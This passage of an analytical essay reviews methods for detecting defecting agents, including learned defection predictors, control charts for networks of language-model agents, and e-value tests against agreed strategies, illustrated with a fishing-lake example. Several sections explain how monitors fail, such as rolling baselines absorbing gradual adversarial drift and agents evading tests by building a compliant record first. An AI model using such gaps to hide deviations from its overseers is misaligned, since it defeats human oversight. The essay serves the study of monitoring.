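None of these programs has a concept of defection. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) added one in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, where agents learn which acts to punish. Each agent $i$ has a defection predictor, a network that receives the agent's own observation and the actions of everyone except one other agent, $j$. It gives a probability to each action that $j$ could take. Tang and colleagues train it to maximise

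$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a^j \sim \sigma}\left[-r^i + \beta H(\sigma)\right]$$

where $r^i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, $\sigma$ is the set of probabilities, and $H(\sigma)$ is their entropy, which is larger when they are more even. The first term pushes probability towards the actions that hurt agent $i$ most, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps it from piling up on a single action. If agent $j$ has $|A|$ possible actions, the predictor labels any action with a probability above $1/|A|$ as a defection. With four actions, the threshold is 25 per cent.

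Punishment leaves both the punisher and the punished agent worse off, and it is heavier for actions the predictor rates as more harmful. The agent also checks whether punishment has worked. If another agent's defections did not fall in seven out of ten past periods, the chance of punishing it drops to 30 per cent.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games. In the coin game, an agent gains 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. In the snow game, clearing snow gives everyone 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. The stag hunt rewards joint hunting. In the foraging game, some agents can eat forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries. The table gives the group's total reward with the trained predictor and with an untrained one that labels actions more or less arbitrarily.

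| Game | Trained predictor | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

Punishing the wrong acts therefore eliminated most of the benefit, and all of it in two games. A rival method that rewarded agents for punishing failed similarly in the coin game, where both agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

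In these games, the act that hurts the observer is usually also the act that a reasonable rule would forbid, so the tests do not show how the predictor labels acts that are harmful but legitimate, or forbidden but harmless. The formula suggests that the predictor could easily label a legitimate act a defection. If the predictor maximises $J$ exactly, it gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward that the action leaves to the observer. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at least one action lies above the threshold unless all actions are equally harmful. The predictor labels that action a defection even if every available action is legitimate.

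Suppose a lake is down to 40 tons, so an equal share of half the stock is 4 tons for each of five boats. Four boats land 4 tons each. Every extra 2 tons the fifth boat takes lowers the next month's stock by 4 tons, and the observer loses a fifth of that, or 0.8 tons. Let $\beta$ be 1, and count this loss as the harm. If the fifth boat can choose between 4, 6 and 8 tons, the predictor gives these catches probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.61. With a threshold of one third, it flags 8 tons and clears 6, although 6 is above the fair share. If the boat can choose between 0, 2 and 4 tons, the probabilities are the same, and the predictor flags 4 tons, which is the fair share.

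The example also helps the predictor by counting a loss that the formula leaves out. The formula uses the observer's reward at the time of the act, but overfishing does not reduce anyone else's catch until the next month.

A label of this kind can mark necessity as defection, because the formula leaves out the other agent's reward and needs. A boat that has used up its savings and lands 7 tons to survive does the observer as much harm as one that lands 7 tons out of greed, so the predictor treats them alike. The predictor can allow for a shock that the observer sees, because the observation is one of its inputs, but nothing leads it to allow for a shock that only the other agent sees.

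The response to punishment doesn't separate adaptation from defection either. A boat that must land 7 tons will do so whatever the fine, so the agent gradually stops punishing it, which is the right result. But Tang and colleagues found that punishment also declined against opponents they had programmed to defect in every round. The method avoids useless punishment, so it spares boats that always defect as well as those that have no choice.

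### Three reasons for landing ten tons

An observer can apply the Bayesian method of BPR+ to causes instead of strategies. Suppose the lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 60, and one boat lands 10 tons when its share is 6. Some months later the capacity returns to 100 and the share to 10. Consider three possible causes:

- **Need:** the skipper has a debt that 6 tons cannot cover. Once the share is back at 10, the boat takes its share.
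- **Old figures:** the skipper works from the previous season's capacity. The boat lands too much after the fall, and only 6 tons after the recovery.
- **Opportunism:** the skipper uses the shock as an excuse. After the recovery the boat lands 14 tons and claims to be making up for the lean months.

No skipper is perfectly predictable, so each cause makes some catches likely and others unlikely. The figures below are invented for the example.

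| Cause | Lands 10 after the fall | Lands 6 after the recovery | Lands 10 after the recovery | Lands 14 after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Old figures | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Opportunism | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If the observer initially considers the three causes equally likely, the probability of each cause after both catches is proportional to the product of its two entries. For a boat that lands 10 tons and then 14, these products are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.49, so the probability of opportunism is $0.49/0.59$, or 83 per cent.

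| What the observer has seen | Need | Old figures | Opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 tons after the fall | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| 10 tons, then 6 after the recovery | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| 10 tons, then 10 after the recovery | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| 10 tons, then 14 after the recovery | 10% | 7% | 83% |

The first catch barely changes the probability of opportunism because all three causes predict it about equally well, even though it looks suspicious for being far above the share. The catch after the recovery is more informative because the causes predict different catches. A skipper with old figures sometimes lands too much and sometimes too little, while an opportunist has no reason to land too little.

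The starting probabilities still matter. If one boat in 20 is an opportunist and the other two causes are equally common, a boat that lands 10 tons and then 14 has only a 34 per cent chance of being an opportunist.

A cautious opportunist could also defeat the test by returning to its proper share as soon as the shock ends. If it did so as reliably as a boat in need, a catch of 10 tons after the recovery would leave the probability of opportunism at 49 per cent and of need at 42. The observer would then have to watch more shocks to tell the two apart. Suppose a boat in need would overfish in 30 per cent of later shocks, and an opportunist in 70 per cent. Overfishing in each of three more shocks would multiply the odds of opportunism over need by almost 13. That calculation treats the shocks as independent, but a boat that is poor during one shock may well still be poor during the next.

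Waiting for the recovery is risky because one boat that keeps landing 10 tons collapses the stock in three harvests, perhaps before the capacity returns. The observer can learn something sooner by telling the skipper the correct capacity. Suppose a skipper with old figures would then cut to 6 tons nine times out of ten, while the other two kinds of skipper would do so only twice out of ten. If the boat still lands 10 tons the next month, the probability that the skipper made an honest mistake falls from 38 per cent to 7 per cent.

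That leaves need at 43 per cent and opportunism at 50. The boats could tell the two apart before the lake recovers by charging for the extra catch, as Rosendorff and Milner propose for tariffs. This would work only if a skipper in need would pay more for it than an opportunist.

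## Control charts for a network of learning agents

An opponent model predicts one agent at a time, which becomes laborious when hundreds of AI agents exchange messages all day. An operator might prefer a single measure of the whole network, with an alarm for when it changes too much. Factories have used alarms like this since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart. A machine that fills bags of flour never fills two exactly alike, and the chart helps its operator decide whether an odd bag reflects ordinary variation or a change in the machine. This method is harder to apply to AI agents because, unlike the flour machine, they are often supposed to learn.

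### Three rules for raising an alarm

A Shewhart chart needs the average $\mu$ of some measurement and its standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of its usual spread, both taken while the process was working properly. It raises an alarm whenever a new observation falls outside the limits

$$\mu \pm k\sigma.$$

The usual choice for $k$ is 3. If the observations follow a bell curve, a healthy process causes a false alarm about once in 370 observations. Suppose the five boats together land 50 tons a month on average, with a standard deviation of 1 ton. The chart raises an alarm at any total below 47 or above 53 tons.

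Because this rule judges each observation alone, it is slow to notice a small change that lasts. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the deviations up. It first expresses each observation as $y_i = (x_i-\mu)/\sigma$, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and then keeps a running total:

$$C_i = \max(0,\ C_{i-1} + y_i - a).$$

The allowance $a$ is usually half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. While the process is healthy, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting rise, the total climbs, and CUSUM raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $h$. A second total detects falls in the same way.

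*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, simulates a process with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven observations, the average rises by about 6.5. The next eight observations all stay within the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. With $a$ at 0.5 and $h$ at 5, the CUSUM total reaches 4.98 on the fourth observation after the rise and sets off the alarm on the fifth, when it reaches 5.91. The table gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm.

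| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is better for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so operators often run both.

A concept-drift detector applies the same idea to the errors of a predictive model. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced one called ADWIN, which sets the length of its own record. It keeps a window of recent errors and, after each new one, compares the average error in an older part of the window with the average in a newer part. In the form given by Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, it signals drift if the two averages differ by more than

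$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}$$

where $|W|$ is the length of the whole window and $\delta$ sets how readily the detector will risk a false alarm. The quantity $m$ grows with the lengths of the two parts and stays small if either is short, so a handful of new errors has to be very different from the old ones to count. After signalling drift, ADWIN drops the older part. Its window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

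ADWIN averages errors, so it needs someone to supply the correct answers, while a Shewhart chart or a CUSUM needs only the measurements. None of the three includes a rule about what the process should be doing.

### Turning a network into one line

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies a Shewhart chart to a small network of language-model agents. To do so, it reduces everything the agents said to one number per time step.

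They ask every agent the same $M$ questions at every step. A separate program, an embedding function, turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. One agent's answers at one step then form a table $\bar X$ with a row for each question. The distance between agent $n$ at time $t$ and agent $n'$ at time $t'$ is

$$D_{(t,n),(t',n')} = \frac{1}{M}\left\lVert \bar{X}^{(t)}_{n} - \bar{X}^{(t')}_{n'} \right\rVert_F,$$

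which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two tables, divided by the number of questions. A standard method called multidimensional scaling then places a point for every agent at every step, so that the distances between points match these figures as closely as possible. It works much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between cities. An agent that keeps giving the same answers stays in one place, and two agents that answer alike sit close together.

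Next, for each pair of steps, the researchers measure how far the whole group of points at one step is from the group at the other. They use those distances to place one point per step on a new map. In the experiments this map has one dimension, so the state of the network at each step is a single number, which a control chart can track as it would the weight of a bag of flour.

The test bed had five agents and 50 questions. Forty questions had fixed answers, and the other ten, like a question about today's weather, had answers that changed with a probability of 4 per cent per step. Each agent began with the answers to eight fixed questions and two changing ones, and the simulation kept its two changing answers up to date. It could learn the rest only by asking other agents, five questions at a time.

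Agents with fixed memories stored a new answer only if they believed they did not already have one. Agents with adaptive memories stored every substantive answer and favoured recent ones when they looked something up. Both kinds answered the fixed questions almost perfectly. On the changing questions, the accuracy of agents with fixed memories soon fell to about 20 per cent. Helm and colleagues describe this as chance level, but an agent that knew only its own two answers out of ten would also score 20 per cent. Agents with adaptive memories did much better, although their accuracy varied more because new answers took time to spread through the network.

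In this environment, an agent had to change its answers to be useful. But a control chart would have made agents that didn't change look better, because the network with fixed memories settled at one position on the line and stayed there. Its chart would have raised no alarm while the agents got four in five of the changing questions wrong. The chart uses only the agents' answers. The researchers used the true answers to plot accuracy separately.

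### A fixed baseline and a rolling one

Both baselines use the same formula for the limits but estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from different steps. For the fixed baseline, Helm and colleagues used steps 100 to 300 and then kept the limits fixed. As the agents kept learning, the network drifted below the old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. No agent in this run was defecting, so all of these alarms were false.

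The rolling baseline used limits recalculated at every step from the latest 200 steps. The limits moved with the network, which stayed mostly inside them. But a rolling baseline can also adjust to gradual defection and so fail to flag it.

The demonstration is persuasive about fixed limits, but the published comparison shows only one run, and the researchers placed the points on the map using data from all time steps at once. An operator watching a live network would have to fix the map in advance from a reference period and trust the agents' behaviour during that period.

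An alarm on the whole network also does not show which agent caused it. Charting each agent separately would help, but would multiply the false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm on one in 370 observations, at least one of a hundred independent charts will give a false alarm in about a quarter of all steps.

*Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018), which proposes self-adjusting charts for industrial processes, warns that a long spell without an alarm is also ambiguous. The process may be healthy, or it may have gone wrong earlier and the chart has adapted to the fault.

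### How a rolling chart absorbs a shock

Legitimate change can come faster than it did in that run. Suppose the boats' total catch has alternated between 49 and 51 tons for years. The lake's capacity then falls from 100 tons to 60, and all five boats correctly cut their catches from the next month, so the total alternates between 29 and 31. A rolling chart sets limits of three standard deviations using the previous 20 months.

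| Month after the fall | Rolling average | Limits | Catch | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 46.9 to 53.1 | 29 | Yes |
| 2 | 49.0 | 34.6 to 63.4 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | 48.0 | 29.3 to 66.7 | 29 | Yes |
| 4 | 47.0 | 24.4 to 69.6 | 31 | No |
| 11 | 40.0 | 9.1 to 70.9 | 29 | No |
| 21 | 30.0 | 26.9 to 33.1 | 29 | No |

The chart raises three false alarms and then stops, long before the old months have left the window. The average has hardly moved by month 4. The alarms stop because a window that mixes catches near 50 with catches near 30 has a very large standard deviation, which pushes the limits apart. If a fraction $p$ of the window comes from after a large shift, a new observation lies roughly

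$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the rolling average. This drops to 3 when $p$ reaches one tenth. With a 200-step window, the alarms after a large shift would therefore last for about 20 steps. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate is back to normal once the whole window comes from after the shift. Their estimate for the period before that treats the standard deviation as unchanged, so it overstates how long a large shift remains detectable.

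By month 21 the chart has fully adjusted to the shift, and its baseline is 30 tons. Until then, it is nearly useless. If the boats went back to landing 50 tons in month 11, which is 20 more than the lake can replace, the total would still be well inside the limits. ADWIN would avoid this long delay by dropping the old months once it detected the change, but it would also treat whatever came next as normal.

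The early alarms do not help identify a cheat either. If four boats cut to 6 tons and the fifth kept landing 10, the total would be about 34. The chart would raise no more alarms than it would for an honest fleet, whose total of 30 is further from the old average.

A fixed chart would be worse here because it would raise an alarm every month that the boats fished sustainably, and would stop raising alarms if they returned to 50 tons and emptied the lake.

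A rolling chart separates fast change from slow change. This was enough in the network of five agents, where honest learning happened to be slow. After a sudden shock, honest agents also change suddenly, so the chart flags their response.

### Does any monitor escape?

Helm and colleagues propose that a monitor should detect adversarial drift without raising extra false alarms when agents respond to real changes in their environment. They show that a monitor with a rolling baseline can miss adversarial drift, while one with a fixed baseline can raise extra false alarms when agents adapt to real changes. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary.

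The same reasoning applies well beyond Shewhart charts. Any monitor that re-estimates its baseline from recent data subtracts out the process's level, so it responds the same way at the old level as at a new one. CUSUM has the same problem. With a rolling baseline, its deviations return to normal once the window has filled with new data, and with a fixed baseline, it adds up legitimate drift until it raises an alarm.

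The theorem about the rolling baseline assumes that, without defection, the network's number is drawn independently from the same distribution at every step. The simulation breaks this assumption because the network drifts and its agents carry most of their memories from one step to the next. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the results to extend to processes whose dependence on the past fades with time.

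When successive steps are correlated, a window of data contains less information than the same number of independent steps would. If nine tenths of each deviation carried over to the next step, 200 steps would provide about as much information about the average as 11 independent ones, and the usual false-alarm rate of one in 370 would not apply. The two halves of the argument also make different assumptions. The proof that a fixed baseline fails assumes that honest behaviour moves to a new average, but the proof that a rolling baseline fails assumes that honest behaviour stays where it was, in which case nobody would need a rolling baseline.

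Helm and colleagues also say that the fixed baseline can detect adversarial drift. It can do so only when defection changes the agents' behaviour, so neither kind of chart would detect boats that kept their catches the same after the capacity fell.

Taken literally, the conjecture covers every monitor, but the argument behind it does not cover one that measures the environment. Suppose each boat has agreed to take a tenth of the stock, and a reliable gauge measures the stock. The monitor can then chart how far each boat's catch departs from that share without having to re-estimate its baseline from recent catches. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of zero could add up a boat's persistent excess without also adding up its honest response to the shock.

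This works because the monitor has a measurement of the conditions and a rule that connects them to the right behaviour, both of which the charts on the agent network lacked. In the simulation, the true answers could have supplied both, because learning brings an agent's answers closer to the truth and corruption takes them further away. Helm and colleagues consider monitors with richer information, such as agents' internal activations, reasoning and memory records. They expect the tradeoff to persist there but call it an open question. However, all of this information is about the agents, and an agent's reasoning does not show whether the lake has really shrunk.

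*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks conditions separately from behaviour, though for predictive models rather than networks of agents. One example is a hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from facts such as a patient's age. One part of the monitor checks whether the patients have changed, and another checks whether the program's errors have become unusual for patients like these. If younger patients start to arrive, the first part detects the change, and the second gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble them. The second part raises no alarm if the program still predicts well. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the errors become unusual although the patients' ages have not changed, and the monitor signals that the relation between patients' characteristics and sepsis has shifted.

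The alarm rule works like a bet. The monitor ranks each new error among earlier ones, and an imaginary gambler with a starting stake of 1 bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. If nothing has changed beyond what the monitor allows for, the gambler cannot expect to profit. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen threshold $c$, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/c$. With $c$ at 100, that is 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, whereas a Shewhart chart is practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

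On the lake, if the stock had often varied between 50 and 100 tons, such a monitor could compare a boat's catch when the stock is at 60 tons with earlier catches at similar stock levels. If the lake had always been full, the monitor would have no similar conditions to compare. Prinster and colleagues design their monitor to raise an alarm when conditions move that far outside past experience. The operator would then learn that the old record no longer applies, but not whether the boat did wrong.

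Measured conditions can also mislead if the agents influence them. The stock may be low because the lake's capacity fell, or because the boats overfished last month. A monitor that adjusts for the stock treats both as environmental changes, so it would accept a boat that took a tenth of the stock left after its own overfishing. Adjusting for capacity avoids this because the boats cannot change it. In a network of AI agents, much of each agent's environment consists of messages from the others, so an operator may struggle to find any measurement that the agents cannot affect.

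## Statistical tests against an agreed strategy

A rolling baseline can adjust to gradual overfishing and so miss it. A monitor avoids this by testing each boat against a standard the boats stated in advance. It then has to decide how much departure from the standard could be due to chance.

Suppose the boats agree that each will land 6 tons in most months but may land 10 tons in one month out of ten, at random, to allow for misjudged hauls. A single catch of 10 tons is then only weak evidence of defection, so the monitor must combine evidence from many months.

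### Betting against compliance

The monitor can start with a stake of 1, like the imaginary gambler in Prinster and colleagues' design, and bet every month that the boat is landing 10 tons too often. For example, the bet could triple the stake after a month with 10 tons and multiply it by 7/9 after a month with 6. If the boat keeps to the agreement, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{9} = 1$, so the monitor cannot expect to profit. If the boat lands 10 tons in 30 per cent of months, the stake tends to grow, and it first reaches 20 after 20 to 27 months on average. Under OPS-DeMo, almost the same boat could have carried on indefinitely in the earlier example.

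The result of such a bet is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested (here, that the boat complies) is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that statisticians have used e-values for most of a century but named them only about five years ago.

The monitor can check its stake any number of times. Suppose it stops betting and raises an alarm as soon as the stake reaches 20. If a compliant boat had more than a 5 per cent chance of taking the stake that high, the average final stake would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, but fair bets cannot raise the average above the starting stake of 1. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. The guarantee for Prinster and colleagues' monitor also relies on this result, called Ville's inequality.

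Conventional tests lack this protection. They usually report a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Raising an alarm when the p-value falls below 5 per cent gives a 5 per cent false alarm rate for one look at a planned amount of data. An operator who looks every month and stops at the first bad result has a higher rate, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Ramdas and Wang link much of the recent failure to reproduce scientific results to practices like this.

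It is also easy to read too much into an e-value. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a low stake is not necessarily evidence of compliance, because the monitor may have bet badly. A bet that always returns the stake unchanged can never detect a breach. In the bet above, the stake tends to shrink against a boat that lands 10 tons in 15 per cent of months, even though that boat is also breaking the agreement.

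A high stake is evidence against compliance, but not necessarily for the particular alternative the bet was based on. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file-compression program that shrinks a supposedly random string of bits. The string is clearly not random, but that doesn't mean the program describes how it arose. Similarly, an alarm about a boat would show that it had probably departed from the agreement, but not whether the skipper was in debt, misinformed or greedy.

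### Testing for equilibrium

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies these bets to games. Its first standard is Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better on average by switching to another action while the others carry on as before. The monitor needs data on the payoff every action would have given, but not on which equilibrium the players are using.

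With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $a_t$ be a player's action in round $t$, $b_t$ the others' actions, and $a'$ some alternative. The monitor calculates

$$X_t = u(a_t, b_t) - u(a', b_t),$$

which is negative if the alternative would have paid more. It multiplies its stake by $1-\lambda X_t$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly it bets. After $t$ rounds the stake is

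$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1-\lambda X_s\right).$$

In equilibrium no alternative does better on average, so $X$ averages at least 0 and the multiplier averages at most 1. The monitor keeps a separate stake for each action of each player and raises an alarm when any stake reaches the total number of actions across all players divided by the permitted error rate. For two players with two actions each and an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is $4/0.05 = 80$.

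If a player passes up a gain of 0.2 in every round, then $X$ is always −0.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the stake grows by 4 per cent a round and passes 80 in round 112, since $\ln 80/\ln 1.04 \approx 111.7$. Small gains take far longer to set off the alarm, almost 11,000 rounds if the gain and $\lambda$ are both 0.02.

A larger bet would raise the alarm sooner here, after 25 rounds with $\lambda$ at 1. But the payoffs may vary. If the alternative were better by 1 in 60 per cent of rounds and worse by 1 in the rest, the average gain would still be 0.2, but a monitor with $\lambda$ at 1 would lose its whole stake the first time the alternative was worse. Gauthier and colleagues prove that setting $\lambda$ equal to the gain protects best against the least favourable pattern. Since the gain is rarely known beforehand, they recommend averaging the stakes from many values of $\lambda$.

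The false-alarm guarantee held in their simulations, which consisted of 300 runs of 4,000 rounds with both players in equilibrium and a permitted error rate of 20 per cent. Cautious bets raised false alarms in 1 per cent of runs, and bolder bets, with $\lambda$ at 0.4, did so in 15 per cent. Both rates were below 20 per cent partly because the runs were of limited length. As *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains, a threshold that protects against false alarms over unlimited time is stricter than it needs to be over a limited one.

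In a larger experiment, 20 players played rock-paper-scissors, each scored against all the others. Fifteen chose evenly among the three actions, as equilibrium requires, and five chose rock 60 per cent of the time. The test raised alarms mostly for the 15 compliant players, because it detects missed gains and they could have done better against the extra rock by switching to paper.

The five biased players were missing almost the same gain as the compliant ones. Under the game's payoffs, switching to paper would have earned a compliant player about 0.053 more a round and a biased player about 0.042 more. The difference arose only because each compliant player faced five biased opponents, while each biased player faced four. Gauthier and colleagues say the test is working correctly, since it identifies where the equilibrium has broken down rather than who broke it. An operator who used the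 test's alarms to decide whom to punish would mostly punish the wrong players.

### Why cooperators set off the alarm

The problem is worse in the prisoner's dilemma. Dividing the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 by 4 puts them on the required scale. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 0.75 but could have got 1 by defecting, so $X$ is −0.25 in every round. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the stake grows by 5 per cent a round and passes 80 in round 90.

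| What the players do every round | Who is flagged in round 90 |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both |
| One cooperates and the other defects | The cooperator |
| Both defect | Nobody |

The test flags the cheated player instead of the cheater. This is expected, because $X$ compares payoffs within one round and holds the partner's action fixed, and under those conditions cooperating lowers the player's own payoff. Cooperation can benefit a player in a repeated game because partners may retaliate later against defection, but $X$ does not include later rounds.

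Gauthier and colleagues offer a version of the test that tolerates small missed gains by adding an allowance to $X$. An allowance of 0.25 would stop the test from flagging the cooperators, but it would also stop it from flagging any other behaviour in this game, because no player can miss a gain larger than 0.25.

The same property could be useful to a competition authority. Sellers that keep prices high together give up the immediate profit from undercutting each other, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest detecting collusion as one use. A monitor meant to protect cooperation needs a different standard.

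### Testing an agreed policy

Their second test supplies one. It compares a player's actions with a target policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the game. For every action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$, the monitor multiplies its stake by

$$E_t = \frac{q(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $q$ is a policy that the monitor suspects the player of using instead. If the player follows $\pi$, this ratio averages exactly 1 in every state. The alarm threshold is the number of players divided by the permitted error rate.

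The state can include the players' previous moves, so the agreed strategy can be tit-for-tat. Suppose two players agree to play it, with a 5 per cent chance of a slip in any round, and the monitor tests whether one of them is instead defecting 95 per cent of the time whatever its partner does. If that player defects after its partner cooperated, the stake grows by a factor of $0.95/0.05 = 19$. If it defects after its partner defected, the stake does not change, because both policies defect in that case with probability 0.95. The threshold is $2/0.05 = 40$, so starting from a stake of 1, two unprovoked defections in a row set off the alarm, but retaliation alone never does.

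The state can also include the condition of the lake. Suppose the boats' policy is to land 10 tons when the lake's capacity is 100 and 6 tons when it is 60, each with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise to land the other amount. The monitor suspects that one boat will land 10 tons with a probability of 90 per cent at either capacity. While capacity is 100, the two policies are identical and the stake stays at 1. After capacity falls to 60, each month in which the boat lands 6 tons divides the stake by nine, and each month in which it lands 10 tons multiplies the stake by nine.

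With five boats and a 5 per cent error rate, the threshold is 100. The stake is 81 after the second excessive catch and 729 after the third, so the alarm comes with the harvest that collapses the stock. If the boats accepted a 10 per cent error rate, the threshold would be 50 and the alarm would come a month earlier, before the collapse.

This arithmetic is useful only if the policy allows some randomness. If the boats had promised to always land exactly 6 tons, one catch of 10 tons would prove a breach. In their soccer experiment, Gauthier and colleagues had to add a little randomness to the target policy because an action with zero probability would have made the stake infinite.

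That experiment used a small soccer game in which an attacker was supposed to follow an equilibrium policy but sometimes played timidly, mostly avoiding moves towards the goal. Detection time grew roughly with the inverse square of the deviation, so halving the share of timid play roughly quadrupled it. In a second game, a predator that was supposed to wander at random secretly chased its prey part of the time. The monitor did not know how often, so it averaged its bets over five guesses at the frequency. Detection times followed the same pattern. In one sample episode, the stake passed the threshold of 20 and reached 30 after eight moves, then fell to about 8 when the predator moved away from the prey. A monitor that checked only after the ninth move would have missed the crossing.

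Neither game included a shared resource or an unexpected shock. In both, the deviation began with the first move, which is the case Gauthier and colleagues design their tests for. If a boat complies for years before it starts to cheat, the test can take longer to detect the cheating, because the stake usually shrinks while the boat complies. In the first example, where the bet triples the stake after a catch of 10 tons, five years of compliance would typically leave a stake of about 0.001. If the boat then began to land 10 tons in 30 per cent of months, detection would take about 65 months instead of about 20.

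The bet on the lake's capacity avoids this, because the suspected policy matches the agreed one until capacity falls. But a monitor can place such a bet only if it has guessed what kind of shock will tempt the boats. Otherwise, it could start a new stake every month alongside the old ones, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so the all-time 5 per cent limit no longer holds. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to e-detectors, a related method for detecting changes that begin partway through monitoring.

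### Punishing on statistical evidence

An alarm deters no one unless it has consequences. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree on how often each will take each action, then see one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them. They compare this to anti-doping, where authorities sanction an athlete once accumulated biological measurements make clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

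In their strategy, each player follows the agreed probabilities and tests whether the others do too. As soon as a test rejects compliance for any player, all players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

In the anytime version, each action multiplies the stake by the player's past frequency of that action divided by its agreed probability. The method adds 1 to every count so no frequency starts at zero. Players don't need to guess how someone might cheat, because the test estimates the alternative strategy from that player's past actions. With $N$ players and a permitted error rate of $\gamma$, the threshold is $N/\gamma$, and the chance that they ever punish a fully compliant group is at most $\gamma$.

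Capitaine and colleagues prove that this test catches any sufficiently large deviation in finite time on average, but only if the deviation is stationary, with the same wrong probabilities in every round. A sufficiently patient player can gain almost nothing from such deviations, so the strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium when only these are considered. But the test uses the whole record, so a player with a very good record could cheat for a while without being caught, and following the strategy may then no longer be its best choice.

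The batch version removes this protection by dividing the game into blocks of equal length and testing each one separately. At the end of each block, the players compare its frequencies with the agreed ones, and if the difference is too large, they punish forever. This works against any pattern of deviation, including one that changes from round to round. It is also approximately subgame perfect: following the strategy remains nearly the best choice from all but some improbable points in the game.

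| | Anytime version | Batch version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Everything since the start | The latest block only |
| Chance of ever punishing a compliant group | At most the chosen rate | Certain in the long run |
| Deviations covered | Stationary only | Any |
| Kind of equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximate subgame perfect, except after rare histories |

In the batch version, false punishment eventually becomes certain because each block brings a new chance of an unlucky result. If that chance were 1 per cent, a compliant group would be more likely than not to have punished itself by the 69th block. Capitaine and colleagues answer that the blocks can be made long enough to delay false punishment until it hardly affects the value that players place on the game.

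The required blocks are extremely long, though. For two players with two actions each, aiming to come within 10 per cent of the cooperative payoff, the formula in the proof gives a block of about 1.1 million rounds and a discount factor within about six billionths of 1. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than needed in practice, but boats that fish once a month could not use a test anywhere near that long.

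### What a permanent punishment does after a false alarm

Green and Porter's cartel returns to cooperation after a price war of fixed length. In *Test-then-Punish*, a false alarm ends cooperation permanently, which harms every player, including those no test flagged.

The average loss is small. If cooperation is worth 3 a round and punishment 1, an error rate of 5 per cent lowers the average to no less than 2.9. But the loss falls entirely on about one group in 20, at worst, which loses two thirds of its income in every later round. That group cannot recover, because once everyone is punishing, an innocent player can only lose by returning to the agreed strategy alone, and the strategy makes no use of evidence that would clear the player. Capitaine and colleagues recommend the anytime version where players dislike risk or care about fairness.

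A punishment of limited length, followed by a fresh test, would harm honest players much less. If each new test has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, a compliant group can expect at most about 0.05 false punishments over the whole future. But cheats could deviate until the test caught them, sit out the punishment and start again. To deter them, their losses from the punishment would have to exceed what they gained before each detection, and detection can be slow.

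### When a shock changes the standard

All these error rates are guaranteed only while an honest agent keeps following the strategy under test. After a shock, an honest agent may have to abandon that strategy, and the guarantee then no longer limits how often the monitor flags honest agents.

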